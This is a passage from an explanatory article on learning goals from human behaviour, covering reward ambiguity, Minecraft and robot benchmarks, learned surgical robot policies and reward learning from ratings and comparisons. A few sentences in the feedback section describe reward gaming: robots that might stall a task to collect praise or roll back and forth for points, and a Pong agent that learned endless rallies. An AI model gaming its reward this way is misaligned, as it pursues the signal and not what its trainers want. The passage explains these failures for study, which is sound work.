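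Some of the ambiguity is harmless. Doubling the reward and adding 100 leaves the order of the routes unchanged, so the robot would behave the same way. But whether the penalty is 2 or 6 per scuff does matter in another flat. If one route there takes 11 minutes with one scuff and another takes 15 minutes with none, the robot takes the first route with a penalty of 2 and the second with a penalty of 6. The programmer can settle this by recording the owner in that flat too, and Armstrong and Mindermann note that watching optimal behaviour in enough different environments resolves this kind of uncertainty.

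The maximum-entropy model also gives a reason to reject the constant reward. If the owner did not care which route she took, each route would have a probability of one third, and her ten drives would be about one-seventh as probable as under the fitted weights. But this comparison is only valid because the formula assumes that she was trying to get something and mostly succeeding.

### Telling a goal from a mistake

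Suppose the owner meant to take the middle route in two of her three fast drives but cut the corners by accident. The recording would be the same, but she would have chosen the fast route once, the middle route eight times and the careful route once. With those counts, the maximum-entropy model gives a rate of 2.5 minutes per scuff instead of 1.5. If we mistake her bad steering for tolerance of scuffs, the robot will scuff more than she would like.

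Armstrong and Mindermann argue that no amount of observation can rule this out. They describe a person by a pair $(p, R)$, where $R$ is her reward function and $p$ is her planner, whatever turns her goals into behaviour, with all its skill and bias. A pair explains her policy $\pi$ if $p(R) = \pi$. Even a machine that knows $\pi$ perfectly, and so can predict everything she will do, still has all these explanations to choose from:

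- She wants quick drives and clean walls and is fairly good at getting them.
- She wants nothing, and her planner produces these movements regardless.
- She wants to make exactly these movements, and she makes them.
- She wants slow drives and scuffed walls and is extremely bad at getting them.

Any reward function can be combined with some planner to produce a person's observed behaviour. A machine that picks one such pair of planner and reward function, then maximises that reward, might therefore be pursuing goals the person does not have. Whatever policy the machine follows, there is a possible reward function under which its shortfall is at least half of the worst possible shortfall.

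When several explanations fit, the usual remedy is to prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a pair's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it, and they show that preferring simpler pairs does not help. The "wants nothing" and "wants these movements" pairs need hardly more code than the behaviour itself. The "wants scuffed walls" pair is the sensible one with two minus signs added, so it is almost exactly as long. They argue that the sensible pair is longer than the simplest ones because it has to specify every bias. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of a person would have to include the size of that difference.

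This last step is the most doubtful, and Armstrong and Mindermann label it a conjecture. A sensible account of a person is complicated, but so is her behaviour. If people do act by pursuing goals imperfectly, the shortest program that reproduces the behaviour might contain those goals and imperfections. In that case the odd pairs, which need the behaviour to be written out first, would be no shorter. The argument may also prove too much, because a similar one could be made about physics. Someone could always replace the laws and starting conditions that physicists use to explain events with a "law" that lists everything that happens, but few people conclude from this that simplicity is a bad guide in physics.

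Two theories in physics that predict the same events are equally good for prediction, but two accounts of a person that predict the same behaviour can call for opposite kinds of help. The essay *preferences as an instinctive stance*, a follow-up to the paper, argues that people attribute preferences to someone to find out what she wants rather than to predict her better. The pair with the minus signs also survives both objections. A strict rule of simplicity might favour the sensible version because it is shorter by two minus signs, but that is a very small difference to use in deciding what a person wants.

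In practice, a programmer can dismiss the theory that the owner wants scuffed walls by assuming that she does not. Armstrong and Mindermann call such premises normative assumptions and suggest that people share many of them, since they often agree about when somebody is being irrational. The maximum-entropy formula is also a normative assumption, because it treats errors as random. It gives wrong results when a person's errors all go in the same direction, such as when someone always cuts the same corner. Deciding whether one fast drive was a slip requires a more specific assumption. The programmer could ask the owner, but taking her answer at face value is another assumption. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people's accounts of their own values can change with the order of the questions.

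### Minecraft tasks that nobody can score

BASALT, the Benchmark for Agents that Solve Almost-Lifelike Tasks, is a set of Minecraft tasks with deliberately vague goals. In one, the player has to make a beautiful waterfall and then take an aesthetic picture of it. The data include videos of people doing each task, but no reward function.

In October 2026, Ryu and colleagues reported results for a system called Mirror, which learns from such videos even when nobody has recorded which keys the players pressed. One model, trained on more than 2,900 hours of Minecraft play and then on the videos for the task, generates a short video of what a human player would do next from the current screen. A second model works out which keys and mouse movements would make that happen. It learned from scratch in five hours of play, by trying actions and storing what each one did. The first model makes a new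 plan from wherever the player has ended up, which limits the build-up of errors.

| Method | Find a cave | Make a waterfall | Build an animal pen | Build a village house |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mirror, without recorded actions | 82% | 36% | 0% | 0% |
| Mirror, with recorded actions | 91% | 45% | 0% | 0% |
| Behavioural cloning | 27% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| KAIROS, inverse reinforcement learning | 27% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
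| GoUp, with hand-written scripts | 36% | 36% | 18% | 91% |
| Human players | 95% | 100% | 95% | 100% |

Copying actions and inferring a reward did equally badly on these tasks. According to Ryu and colleagues, methods trained on recorded actions drifted into unfamiliar situations in tasks with several steps, such as the waterfall. No learned method, including several large models that follow written instructions, ever built the pen or the house. GoUp, whose programmers wrote out the building steps by hand, built the house in 91% of attempts, so direct programming still works far better than learning from people for that task.

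The percentages are coarse because the researchers tested the systems in 11 game worlds, so 36% means four of them. More importantly, Ryu and colleagues had to decide what counted as success, and they counted a waterfall if the player had placed the water and was facing it in the last frame. That is a fair way to compare systems, but an ugly waterfall would score the same as a beautiful one. Mirror's waterfalls may well look good, because Mirror learned from videos by people who were trying to make beautiful ones.

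### Robots that could build but did not know what

If demonstrations are useful mainly because they convey the goal, removing them should reduce performance most when the instructions don't state the goal. *Encore* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, September 2026) comes close to testing this. The researchers gave a coding agent, an AI model that writes and runs programs, a sentence describing a robot task and up to three demonstrations. The agent examined the demonstrations without training on them, using camera images from key moments, a list of when the gripper opened and closed, and the full record of movements and commands. It then wrote a program to control the robot, tested it on 15 practice layouts and submitted a final version. The researchers scored that version on 50 new layouts, and the agent never had access to the success test.

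Some of the tasks came from RoboDojo, a set of simulated tasks for two-armed robots. Its instructions often omit the goal. For example, one instruction is to build a tower of wooden blocks and boards, but only a particular tower counts as a success. On the first ten tasks, the programs succeeded in 95 of 450 episodes with three demonstrations, in 40 with one, and in none without any. All 95 successes came from four of the tasks. In each of those four, the agent without demonstrations had worked out how to handle the objects but could not tell what to make, and one such agent wrote in its notes that "the manipulation is solved; the target structure is not known."

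When the sentence did state the goal, demonstrations made little difference to the final result. On 60 variations of simpler tasks, programs succeeded in 96.3% of episodes with three demonstrations and 94.9% without. The demonstrations mostly saved time. With them, the agent's first program worked on at least one practice layout in 29 of the 60 variations, compared with only one variation without them.

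The contrast supports the idea that demonstrations can specify a goal that nobody has written down, but it rests on few cases. The agent wrote one final program for each task, so the 450 episodes in each condition test only nine programs (one of the ten tasks had no demonstration data). Chance probably has a large effect. On a task about arranging objects by number, the program written from one demonstration succeeded 31 times in 50, while the one written from three never succeeded. Even 95 successes in 450 episodes is a failure rate of about 79%.

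### What the recording leaves out

A policy that copied the owner perfectly would also copy her scuffs. To do better than she does, the robot needs a further signal about which parts of her driving were good. Inverse reinforcement learning can supply one by inferring a reward, and a robot that plans better than she does can score higher on that reward. This helps only if the inference correctly separated her goals from her mistakes. Small gains are possible without any reward. When Ryu and colleagues gave Mirror video from an expert program playing Atari games, it beat the expert by 10% in one game and 25% in another. The expert had been pressing the fire button when this had no effect or interfered with the next shot. Mirror reproduced what happened on the screen without those presses, but it had no way to find a better strategy.

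The policy has to extrapolate in situations that no demonstrator has met. When Mirror learned a longer Minecraft task without recorded actions, it made an iron pickaxe but did not mine diamonds. Ryu and colleagues explain that its imperfect control often put it in positions that human players rarely reach, and that its planning model had only a few hours of video for each of the later stages. More recordings of good play would help only partly, because good players avoid those positions. Likewise, a hundred recordings of uneventful stitching don't show what to do when a blood vessel starts to bleed.

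A recording also does not include the reason for an action. When demonstrators in Kang and colleagues' experiment played tic-tac-toe, they paused between turns. The agent with the full recording copied the pauses and ran out of time, so its program succeeded only five times in 50. An agent that received just the images had no pauses to copy and succeeded 21 times. In another task, the agent with demonstrations never found a way to hold a plate long enough to carry it, and gave up after 11 versions of its program. The agent without demonstrations kept trying, found a different grip and succeeded every time.

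In another task, a seemingly incidental detail of the demonstrations was essential. To open a bottom drawer, the robot had to push down on the handle while pulling, because its fingers did not fit around the bar. An agent without demonstrations never discovered this in 33 versions of its program and concluded that the drawer could not be opened. The demonstrations showed the middle drawer, but their recorded commands included the downward push, and the program based on them opened the bottom drawer in all 50 episodes. In an earlier test with a bottom drawer, images of the demonstration without the commands worked no better than having no demonstration.

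Recordings miss much of what an expert does with her hands. Tsuji and colleagues point out that contact forces cannot be measured directly from images, and that the hand or tool often hides the point of contact. A video of an excellent surgeon therefore does not show how hard she pulled, and neither do the records of an older da Vinci robot.

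## Teleoperation in surgery: operator, teacher and backup

Every operation with a da Vinci robot is teleoperated, because the surgeon controls the robot's movements from a console. The robot can record those movements, and a policy can learn from the recordings. Once the policy controls the instruments, the surgeon can stay at the console and take over if the policy makes a mistake.

### The surgeon in control

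While a surgeon controls the robot, nobody has to define success. If she sees a stretched piece of bowel turn pale, she can loosen her grip without a programmer having to set a threshold for paleness. The software only has to copy her hand movements on a smaller scale. This arrangement is now routine. *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution* (Yee, Oh and colleagues, 2026) cites the manufacturer's figure of about 3.15 million da Vinci procedures worldwide in 2025.

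The main drawback of teleoperation is how much of the surgeon's time it takes. She has to watch and steer throughout, so a hospital with ten robots and four free surgeons can use only four robots at a time. She can work from another city, but distance adds a delay. In 2001 a team led by Jacques Marescaux in New York removed the gallbladder of a patient in Strasbourg, with about 155 milliseconds between a hand movement and its appearance on the screen. An instrument moving at 50 mm per second travels nearly 8 mm in that time. A surgeon can compensate by moving more slowly, but this makes the operation longer.

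### The da Vinci as a source of data

A da Vinci robot has to measure its own joints to follow the surgeon's hands, so it produces a record of her movements as a by-product. Ordinary keyhole surgery with hand-held instruments leaves only the video. Yee and colleagues cite a sample of US hospital admissions from 2012 to 2019 in which about three-quarters of minimally invasive abdominal operations were done with hand-held instruments.

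Researchers can't use most of a surgical robot's records. *SurgVIL* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) explains that regulations and robot manufacturers often restrict the collection of movement data in hospitals. Research groups therefore record their own demonstrations in laboratories, usually on rubber models or dead tissue. This requires a surgical robot and a skilled operator, and *Surgical WAM* (Bao, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives the typical dataset size as a few hundred to a few thousand demonstrations.

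### Why the robot learns relative movements

In 2024 a group that included researchers from Johns Hopkins and Stanford introduced the Surgical Robot Transformer (SRT), which learns from such recordings on the da Vinci Research Kit. One person teleoperated the robot to record 224 demonstrations of lifting the corner of a rubber pad, 250 of picking up a needle and passing it to the other arm, and 500 of tying a knot. The policy, trained by behavioural cloning, uses the current camera images to predict a short sequence of movements for both arms.

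The robot's inaccurate record of its own position was a serious obstacle. Before an operation, staff move each arm into place by hand, and the joints they move have imprecise sensors, so the calculated position of an instrument tip can be wrong by up to 5 cm. The error changes whenever someone repositions the arm. Sheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) found the same problem in *Learning Surgical Robotic Manipulation with 3D Spatial Priors* and concluded that policies based on absolute positions were not feasible on such robots.

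Suppose the recorded position is always the true position $p$ plus an error $e$, which was 30 mm when the operator recorded her demonstrations. On the day of the test, someone has moved the arm and the error is 10 mm. A policy that has learned to send the tip to a recorded position will miss by 20 mm. But if the policy learns the change from one position to the next, the error cancels:

$$(p_2 + e) - (p_1 + e) = p_2 - p_1$$

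This works as long as the error stays nearly constant during one short movement. SRT tested this by recording a path, moving the arms and replaying the path. The typical error of the absolute version rose from 0.6 mm to as much as 2.8 mm, while the relative versions stayed within 0.9 mm.

| What the policy outputs | Lift the pad | Pick up and pass the needle | Tie a knot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute positions | 0 of 10 | 0 of 9 | 0 of 20 |
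| Changes as seen from the instrument | 10 of 10 | 5 of 9 | 18 of 20 |
| Shifts as seen from the camera, turns as seen from the instrument | 10 of 10 | 9 of 9 | 18 of 20 |
| The same, without cameras on the instruments | not tested | 6 of 9 | 4 of 20 |

The second version had trouble passing the needle, probably because the gripper turns about 90 degrees on the way. As it turns, the direction that is "left" relative to the instrument changes, so the policy has to work out the instrument's angle before it can choose a direction.

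The last row matters for hospital use because the best results depended on cameras mounted on the instruments, which da Vinci robots in hospitals do not normally have. The SRT researchers used large off-the-shelf cameras that would not suit real operations, though they suggest that cameras 1 to 2 mm across could replace them. Sheng and colleagues point out that an instrument with an extra camera does not fit through the trocar, the narrow tube through which instruments enter the body. Their system instead tries to get more depth information from the endoscope's two lenses.

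### A planner that gives instructions in words

Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *SRT-H*, extended the method to part of a gallbladder removal. The surgeon has to close the duct and the artery that connect the gallbladder to the rest of the body, using metal clips, and then cut them. This takes a long series of grasping, clipping and cutting movements, and a policy that sees only the last moment can easily lose track of where it is. The "H" stands for hierarchy, because the system has two policies:

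1. The high-level policy takes the current images and outputs a short instruction in words.
2. The low-level policy takes the images and the instruction and outputs the next few relative movements.
3. The robot makes these movements, and the cameras supply new images.
4. The high-level policy then continues with the same task, goes on to the next one, or outputs a correction if an arm has gone astray.

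heise online's *Surgical robot performs gallbladder surgery independently* describes the training material as 17 hours of video in which researchers remove gallbladders from animal cadavers, with captions that describe each step. Video alone would not have been enough to train the low-level policy. The recordings also include the movements of the robot's arms, which Chen and colleagues later used to check their own estimates.

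Corrections use the same channel as ordinary instructions, so a person can give them too. Periop Leader (2025) reports that the robot responded to spoken commands such as "move the left arm a bit to the left". For this to work, the low-level policy needs recordings of small recovery movements, each labelled with the matching words. The high-level policy needs images of an arm in the wrong place, each paired with what a person would say on seeing it. Someone who watches the robot and speaks up when it errs supplies these image and speech pairs.

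This uses the idea of DAgger, but the expert's labels are sentences instead of motor commands. Sentences are easier to supply but less precise, so the low-level policy has to convert "a bit" into a distance.

Kim and colleagues tested the system ex vivo (on organs outside a living body), using eight gallbladders it had not encountered in training. It completed all eight without human intervention, which is impressive for a task of this length, but a system that succeeds only 69% of the time would still complete eight in a row about one time in 20. The researchers defined success themselves, and with dead tissue they could judge only whether the robot had completed the steps properly. A living patient might have bled during the operation or leaked bile a few days later.

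The most feared mistake in gallbladder removal is damage to the main bile duct, which happens in a few of every thousand operations by human surgeons. It would take about 1,000 consecutive operations without this injury to show with 95% confidence that the robot's rate was below 3 in 1,000. The tests on eight gallbladders support the claim that a robot can carry out this part of the procedure on organs that differ in shape. Axel Krieger, one of the researchers, went further, telling the press that the work brings robots that "truly understand surgical procedures".

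The system also started after people had chosen the operation and prepared the organ. People make a similar choice in SutureBot, a set of suturing tests that Haworth and colleagues published in 2025 with 1,890 demonstrations. The policy learns from the demonstrations how to insert a needle, but a person chooses where it should enter. Giving the policy this entry point as well as the name of the task made its needle placement 59% to 74% more accurate than giving it the task name alone.

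### An assistant that holds the thread

A robot could also do some of a surgical assistant's work. In open surgery, an assistant usually grasps the loose thread after each stitch and holds it taut so that the stitch does not slacken. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Imitation Learning for Robot Assistance in Open Surgery*, trained a cheap robot arm to do this on a silicone model of skin.

Wang and colleagues used a different robot in place of the surgical one, but still recorded their demonstrations on a robot. An operator moved one arm by hand while a second, identical arm copied it, and the system stored the joint positions with images from two webcams. They collected 160 demonstrations, less than an hour of movement in total. The recordings did not measure how hard the robot pulled on the thread. They say that a proper test of the tension would need real tissue, because silicone responds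 differently.

The researchers compared four policies with 20 attempts each. A person held the thread still, and the robot succeeded if it got the thread into its gripper. The best policy, which had learned from other robots' data before it received these demonstrations, succeeded in 75% of attempts. Most failures came from misjudging depth. When the researchers removed the blue surgical drape around the model, this policy's success rate fell to 50%, and the rates of two others fell to 10%.

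The better-known figure of 92% comes from a separate trial in which the best policy assisted a surgeon as she sewed, following the thread properly on 23 of 25 stitches. The surgeon was allowed to nudge the thread by a few millimetres, as she might for a human assistant, and a stitch counted unless she had to interrupt her work. This is a sensible test of whether the robot is useful, but it is easier than the other test, so the two figures do not show that the robot did better with a surgeon. The robot completed three of the five rounds of five stitches without a failure. In the other two, the surgeon had to put down an instrument to correct it.

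### Sensors on the surgeon's own instruments

Yee and colleagues collected demonstrations without a robot. They attached a small sensor unit to the shaft of an ordinary hand-held instrument and recorded surgeons removing a rabbit's appendix. A rigid instrument that enters the body through a trocar can only tilt in two directions, turn about its own axis and slide in and out. A motion sensor measures the tilting and turning, a light sensor measures how deep the instrument is inserted, and a magnetic sensor on the handle measures how wide the jaws are open.

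The sensors have different delays. In the first version, the depth reading arrived about a third of a second late, while the angle readings were almost immediate, so the raw record combined the instrument's current angle with an older depth. The researchers measured each delay against a robot arm whose position they knew, then shifted each reading back by its own delay. In simulation, a policy trained on the corrected data lifted the appendix safely in 13 of 16 attempts, compared with 3 of 16 for one trained on the uncorrected data.

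The researchers trained the final policy on 849 demonstrations from four live rabbits, a little over two hours in total. They then tested it on four other live rabbits, with two general-purpose robot arms holding the instruments. The surgeon positioned the instruments and handed control to the policy, which grasped and lifted the appendix, brought in the second instrument and cut through the tissue with an electric current.

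The policy completed this in three of the four animals, in 15 to 34 seconds. In the fourth, a safety limit on the arm's joints stopped the robot before the policy could act, and the surgeon finished by hand. A vision model was supposed to recognise the phase of the operation, but its output matched the surgeon's judgement only about a quarter of the time, so she pressed a key to start each phase.

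The sensors did not measure force. The recorded direction of the instrument also drifted, so the researchers could rely on it only over short movements. Because hand-held instruments of this kind have no wrist, the recordings can't teach a da Vinci robot to use its own wrists. However, the method could make training data out of ordinary operations, which usually leave no record of movement. It also worked on living tissue, and the researchers found that practice data from dead rabbits added almost nothing once they had all the recordings from live ones.

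### Movements estimated from video

The largest untapped supply of demonstrations is the video that hospitals already keep. Video doesn't include measurements of the instrument's movements, so a program has to estimate them by adjusting a computer model of the instrument until the image it produces matches the video frame.

*SurgiPose* (2025) compared policies trained on the robot's recorded movements with policies trained on movements estimated from video. With the estimated movements, success fell from 100% to 70% at lifting tissue and from 80% to 60% at picking up a needle.

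Chen and colleagues improved the estimates and used them as a supplement to robot recordings. Their average position error was 6.3 mm for a needle holder and 9.5 mm for a pair of curved scissors, which is large for surgery. To limit the damage, they gave the videos half as much weight in training:

$$L = L_{\text{robot}} + 0.5\,L_{\text{video}}$$

Chen and colleagues trained three policies on 700 robot recordings, with and without 700 additional videos, and gave each 20 attempts in each setting. The robot recordings, made on rubber models, teach precise movement, and the videos show what real tissue looks like. In the cutting task, the policy had to cut a duct or artery that already had clips on it.

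| Setting | Robot recordings only | With videos |
|---|---|---|
| Rubber model | 42 of 60 | 44 of 60 |
| Real gallbladder | 7 of 60 | 32 of 60 |
| Real gallbladder with unusual or partly covered anatomy | 10 of 60 | 24 of 60 |

In the needle task, policies trained on 500 robot recordings on the rubber model succeeded in 11 of 60 attempts on pig liver and gallbladder. Adding 500 videos raised the number of successes to 25, while adding 500 more robot recordings reduced it to 5.

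To test whether the estimated movements mattered, the researchers also trained policies on the same videos with every movement set to zero. These policies succeeded 11 times, as often as policies trained without the videos. The comparison may exaggerate the value of the estimates, because training with zero labels makes a policy keep still in response to images of real tissue. Bao and colleagues avoided false labels by training a model first to predict how surgical video continues, and then on recorded movements. Average success on four simulated tasks rose from 63.5% to 77.8%.

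The videos for the cutting task also came from the laboratory recordings used for Kim and colleagues' gallbladder system, so it is less certain that hospital videos, with more smoke, blood and camera movement, would help as much. Even with the videos, the policies failed in almost half of the attempts on ordinary gallbladders.

### The surgeon as backup

In Yee and colleagues' rabbit experiment, the surgeon could take back control at any moment. A takeover can protect the patient, and if the robot records it, it can also serve as a correction for training, because the recording shows the policy's mistake and how the surgeon recovered from it. The experiment used the surgeon only as a safeguard and did not train the policy on her actions.

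A takeover is harder to interpret than a demonstration. Suppose the surgeon needs one second to notice a problem and react. Yee and colleagues limited the speed of the instruments to 50 mm per second, so the tip could travel 5 cm in that time. The wrong movement happened during that second or earlier, but the record does not show which movement it was. The surgeon may also have taken over because she would have done the job differently, even if the policy would have done it well enough.

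If the supervising surgeon does not step in, everything could have been fine or she could have missed something. Her attention is likely to be worst when the policy is good. If she needs to intervene in only one operation in 200, she still has to watch the other 199 just as closely. A surgeon who is moving the instruments herself has no such trouble staying alert. The policy may save the supervising surgeon effort, but it saves little of her time as long as she has to watch.

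By one measure, the policy was safer than human control on the day of the rabbit tests. The robot's software monitored how far each instrument strayed from its entry point, where a large error would tear the wound. Under the policy, the error never exceeded 0.84 mm. Every error above the 5 mm safety limit happened while a person was teleoperating the arms.

### What robots may do to patients

Researchers often describe a surgical robot's independence on a scale that Guang-Zhong Yang and colleagues proposed in 2017:

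| Level | The robot | The surgeon |
|---|---|---|
| 0, no autonomy | copies her movements | controls everything |
| 1, assistance | steadies or restricts her movements | stays in control throughout |
| 2, task autonomy | carries out a task | chooses and starts each task |
| 3, conditional autonomy | proposes a plan and carries it out | selects or approves the plan |
| 4, high autonomy | makes medical decisions | supervises |
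| 5, full autonomy | performs the whole operation | has no part in it |

The rabbit operation is closest to level 2, since the surgeon started each phase. Kim and colleagues' system is harder to place because it chose its own next step, but it has only worked on dead tissue.

In 2024 Lee, Baker and colleagues reviewed the 49 surgical robots that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared from 2015 to 2023. They used a similar scale that started at level 1. They rated 86% of the robots at level 1 and three robots (6%) at level 3, with none higher.

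Robots have acted most independently on living patients where a surgeon can plan the whole operation in advance. The TSolution One, which the FDA cleared for knee replacement in 2019, mills the bone to a shape that the surgeon has approved on a scan. The AquaBeam, which the FDA authorised in 2017, uses a jet of water to remove prostate tissue inside an outline that the surgeon draws on an ultrasound image. Both robots make the cuts themselves, under supervision. In each case the surgeon decides beforehand what shape is right, and a program can then check the tool's position against that shape.

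No published report seems to describe a robot that learned from demonstrations and then cut or stitched a human patient's soft tissue by itself. Research on live animals is further along. In work published in 2022, a robot called STAR joined pieces of bowel in live pigs, but it relied on hand-built planning software and markers on the tissue. In 2026, Yee and colleagues reported what they believe was the first learned policy to cut with electricity in a living animal. They tested it on four rabbits, and regulators would presumably want much more evidence before a trial on people.

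### Judging a robot that copies a surgeon

Behavioural cloning does produce a score, which measures how closely the policy's movements match the surgeon's in recordings held back from training. Yee and colleagues compared versions of their policy in simulation and found that the versions with better scores operated less safely. As they let training change more of the policy's vision model, the average error on held-back recordings fell from 0.152 to 0.142, but the share of attempts in which an instrument strayed dangerously from its entry point rose from 6% to 69%.

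Errors that build up during an attempt could explain this. The researchers therefore needed another way to choose among their 31 designs, and used the share of attempts in which the robot lifted the appendix, reached the right place and closed its jaws on the tissue without straying. They could not just pick the design that strayed least, because a robot that does nothing never strays. They had to write a success measure to select the policy, even though they had trained it without writing a reward function.

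Researchers in every study of this kind have to choose what counts as success. Chen and colleagues counted a cut as successful if the robot completed it without hurting other tissue, and they stopped an attempt by hand if they judged that the robot was likely to do damage. The SRT researchers counted needles picked up. When they placed the needle on a piece of pork, the robot succeeded in nine attempts out of nine, the same as on rubber. That count did not reflect their observation that the robot's movements were much worse on pork and its grasp of the needle much less accurate.

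Someone also has to decide which surgeon to copy. Wang and colleagues used a single operator to keep the style consistent, as the SRT researchers did. A policy that averages several surgeons' movements can produce a movement that none of them would make. If one surgeon passes 10 mm to the left of a blood vessel and another passes 10 mm to the right, the average path goes straight through it. Newer policies can represent both routes and select one, but they have no measure of whether one route was better. Somebody has to rate the surgeons or follow up their patients to find that out, and both methods have difficulties.

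Yee and colleagues did follow up their four rabbits. All survived the week after the operation, and nobody found any obvious abnormality. This measures what a patient wants much better than a count of completed steps does. But the rabbit whose operation the surgeon finished by hand did as well as the other three, and four animals are far too few to show whether the policy operates better or worse than the surgeons it learned from.

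## Learning a reward from ratings, comparisons and corrections

Anyone who can judge which surgeon a robot should copy can probably also judge the robot's own attempts, and the robot can learn directly from those judgements. This may be easier than demonstrating the task or writing a reward function. For example, a person can easily watch two attempts by a simulated one-legged robot and say which looks more like a backflip. To demonstrate a backflip, she would have to control joints that are nothing like her own, and to write a reward function she would have to define a backflip in terms of heights and joint speeds.

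Judging a task is easier than doing it only if the person can perceive what matters soon enough. A surgeon can see at once that a stitch is crooked, but not whether the join will leak next week. Sometimes judging is harder. A surgeon tying a knot by hand feels the tension in the thread, while a colleague watching the video has to guess it.

### A running score from a trainer

The simplest kind of feedback is a running score, in which a person watches the robot and presses one button for good and another for bad. In 2009 Bradley Knox and Peter Stone published a method called TAMER that learns from these presses. It fits a function $\hat H(s,a)$ that predicts the trainer's score for action $a$ in situation $s$, and the robot takes the action with the highest prediction:

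$$\pi(s) = \arg\max_a \hat H(s,a)$$

Unlike the return, this has no sum over future steps. TAMER assumes the trainer has thought ahead, so if she approves of a left turn, she approves of where it leads. *Active Reinforcement Learning* (Krueger, Evans and colleagues, 2020) describes her signal as a judgement of an action's value, like the $Q$ in Q-learning, rather than a reward. People also take a moment to react, and by then a fast robot has taken other actions. TAMER therefore divides the credit from each press among the last few actions, according to how likely each was to have caused it.

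Treating the presses as ordinary rewards can cause problems because trainers tend to praise more than they punish. A robot that maximised its total approval might delay finishing the task to collect more praise, much as the wheeled robot could collect points by rolling back and forth.

TAMER assumes that the same action in the same situation deserves the same score throughout training. But in 2017 James MacGlashan and colleagues found that when people trained a virtual dog, their feedback for a behaviour depended on how the dog had behaved before. A trainer may praise a mediocre attempt if the dog used to do nothing, but scold the dog for the same attempt if it used to do better.

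MacGlashan and colleagues' method, COACH, interprets the trainer's score as an advantage:

$$A^{\pi}(s,a) = Q^{\pi}(s,a) - V^{\pi}(s)$$

$V^{\pi}(s)$ is the average return that the current policy gets from situation $s$, so the advantage measures how much better an action is than what the dog usually does. Suppose fetching a ball is worth 10, walking halfway to it 5, and staying put 0. While the dog mostly stays put and averages 1, walking halfway has an advantage of +4. Once the dog mostly fetches and averages 9, walking halfway has an advantage of −4. TAMER would have to fit one number to both scores. COACH makes an action more or less likely in proportion to the latest score, so the score only has to be right for the dog's current policy.

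But COACH learns only while the trainer is giving feedback. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, thought this was infeasible for video games that take thousands of hours of practice. So they used people's judgements to train a reward model, a learned reward function that can score practice nobody watches.

### Choosing the better of two clips

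Christiano and colleagues asked people to compare short video clips because they found that people give consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores. Scores, like listeners' star ratings, depend on each person's own scale, which may also change over an afternoon. The survey *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019) likewise describes comparisons as natural feedback to ask for when people would find a task hard to demonstrate or score.

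The program needs a formula that connects comparisons to rewards. Let $r_1$ and $r_2$ be the total rewards that the model gives to the two clips. The Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, gives the probability that a person will choose the first clip:

$$P(\text{first preferred}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_1 - r_2)}}$$

If the totals are equal, the probability is 0.5. A difference of 1 gives 0.73, a difference of 2 gives 0.88, and a difference of 5 gives 0.993. This is the maximum-entropy formula from inverse reinforcement learning with only two trajectories to choose from.

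To fit the reward model, the program minimises this loss over all the comparisons:

$$L = -\sum \ln P(\text{the clip that the person chose})$$

If the model rates the first clip 2 points higher and the person agrees, that comparison adds 0.13 to the loss. If she chooses the other clip, the comparison adds 2.13, and the program changes the model's parameters to narrow the gap or reverse it. If she calls the clips equal, the comparison adds the average of the two values.

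Inconsistent answers also indicate how far apart two clips' rewards are. If people choose the first clip eight times in ten, the best-fitting difference is $\ln(0.8/0.2)$, or 1.39. If they choose it every time, there is no best-fitting difference, because a larger one always lowers the loss slightly. Christiano and colleagues therefore penalised large parameters. They also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, so the predicted probability of either choice never exceeds 95%. With that assumption, if someone carelessly chooses the lower-scoring clip from a pair 10 points apart, the answer adds about 3 to the loss instead of about 10.

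Training runs as a loop:

1. The policy practises, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts it to raise the total reward that the model predicts.
2. The program takes pairs of clips from this practice, each one or two seconds long, and shows them to a person.
3. She picks the better clip, calls them equal, or says she can't compare them, in which case the program discards the pair.
4. The program refits the reward model to all the answers so far, and the policy continues with the new version.

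### The backflip and the tasks with a known score

Other researchers had learned rewards from comparisons before 2017, mostly in small problems with hand-chosen features. Christiano and colleagues extended the method to neural networks, and most later work builds on their version. Their one-legged robot learned to do backflips and land upright from 900 comparisons, which one of the researchers made in less than an hour. Meanwhile, the robot practised for about 70 hours in simulation, according to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017). The researchers also spent two hours writing a reward function for the backflip, using terms for backward rotation, height and a few other quantities, which worked but produced a flip they thought much less elegant.

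Nobody can measure how well the robot learned to be elegant, so the researchers also tried tasks with a known score and hid the score from the learner. On eight simulated robotics tasks, training on 700 human comparisons came close to matching training on the true score. Results on Atari games were more mixed, with 5,500 comparisons per game. In the racing game Enduro, the system did better than the same kind of learner trained on the true score, because raters gave credit for any progress towards passing another car. In Q\*bert, it never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing to watch.

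Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 comparisons take about five hours of human labour, or roughly $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with about $25 for the computing. A surgeon's time costs far more, and a surgeon may need longer than the three to five seconds that a contractor spent on each pair of clips.

The comparisons have to continue while the policy learns. When the researchers collected them all at the start, the system sometimes learned to avoid losing points in Pong but not to score, so it played endless rallies. Early practice had apparently given the reward model little information about winning a point.

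### Ranked attempts at cutting tissue

Comparisons can also make imperfect demonstrations useful. *Reward Learning from Suboptimal Demonstrations with Applications in Surgical Electrocautery* (Karimi, Ho and colleagues, 2024) tests this on electrocautery, which cuts tissue with heat from an electric current. Suppose three attempts end 8, 5 and 3 cm from the place to cut, and someone ranks the closer ones higher. Behavioural cloning would copy the misses. A reward model can learn from the ranking that closer is better, and a policy that maximises this reward can reach the right place even though no demonstration did.

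In the main task, a flap of tissue was attached at one point to the surface beneath it, and the robot had to reach that point. Its camera supplied a point cloud, a list of positions on the surfaces in view. Because it viewed the scene from one side, the cloud was incomplete, and the robot had to work out the attachment point from the shape of the flap when something lifted it. The researchers proceeded as follows:

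1. They trained a neural network on 10,000 simulated pieces of tissue to compress each cloud of 256 points into 256 numbers from which it could reconstruct the cloud.
2. A deliberately imperfect planning program made 30 attempts in each of 60 simulated scenes.
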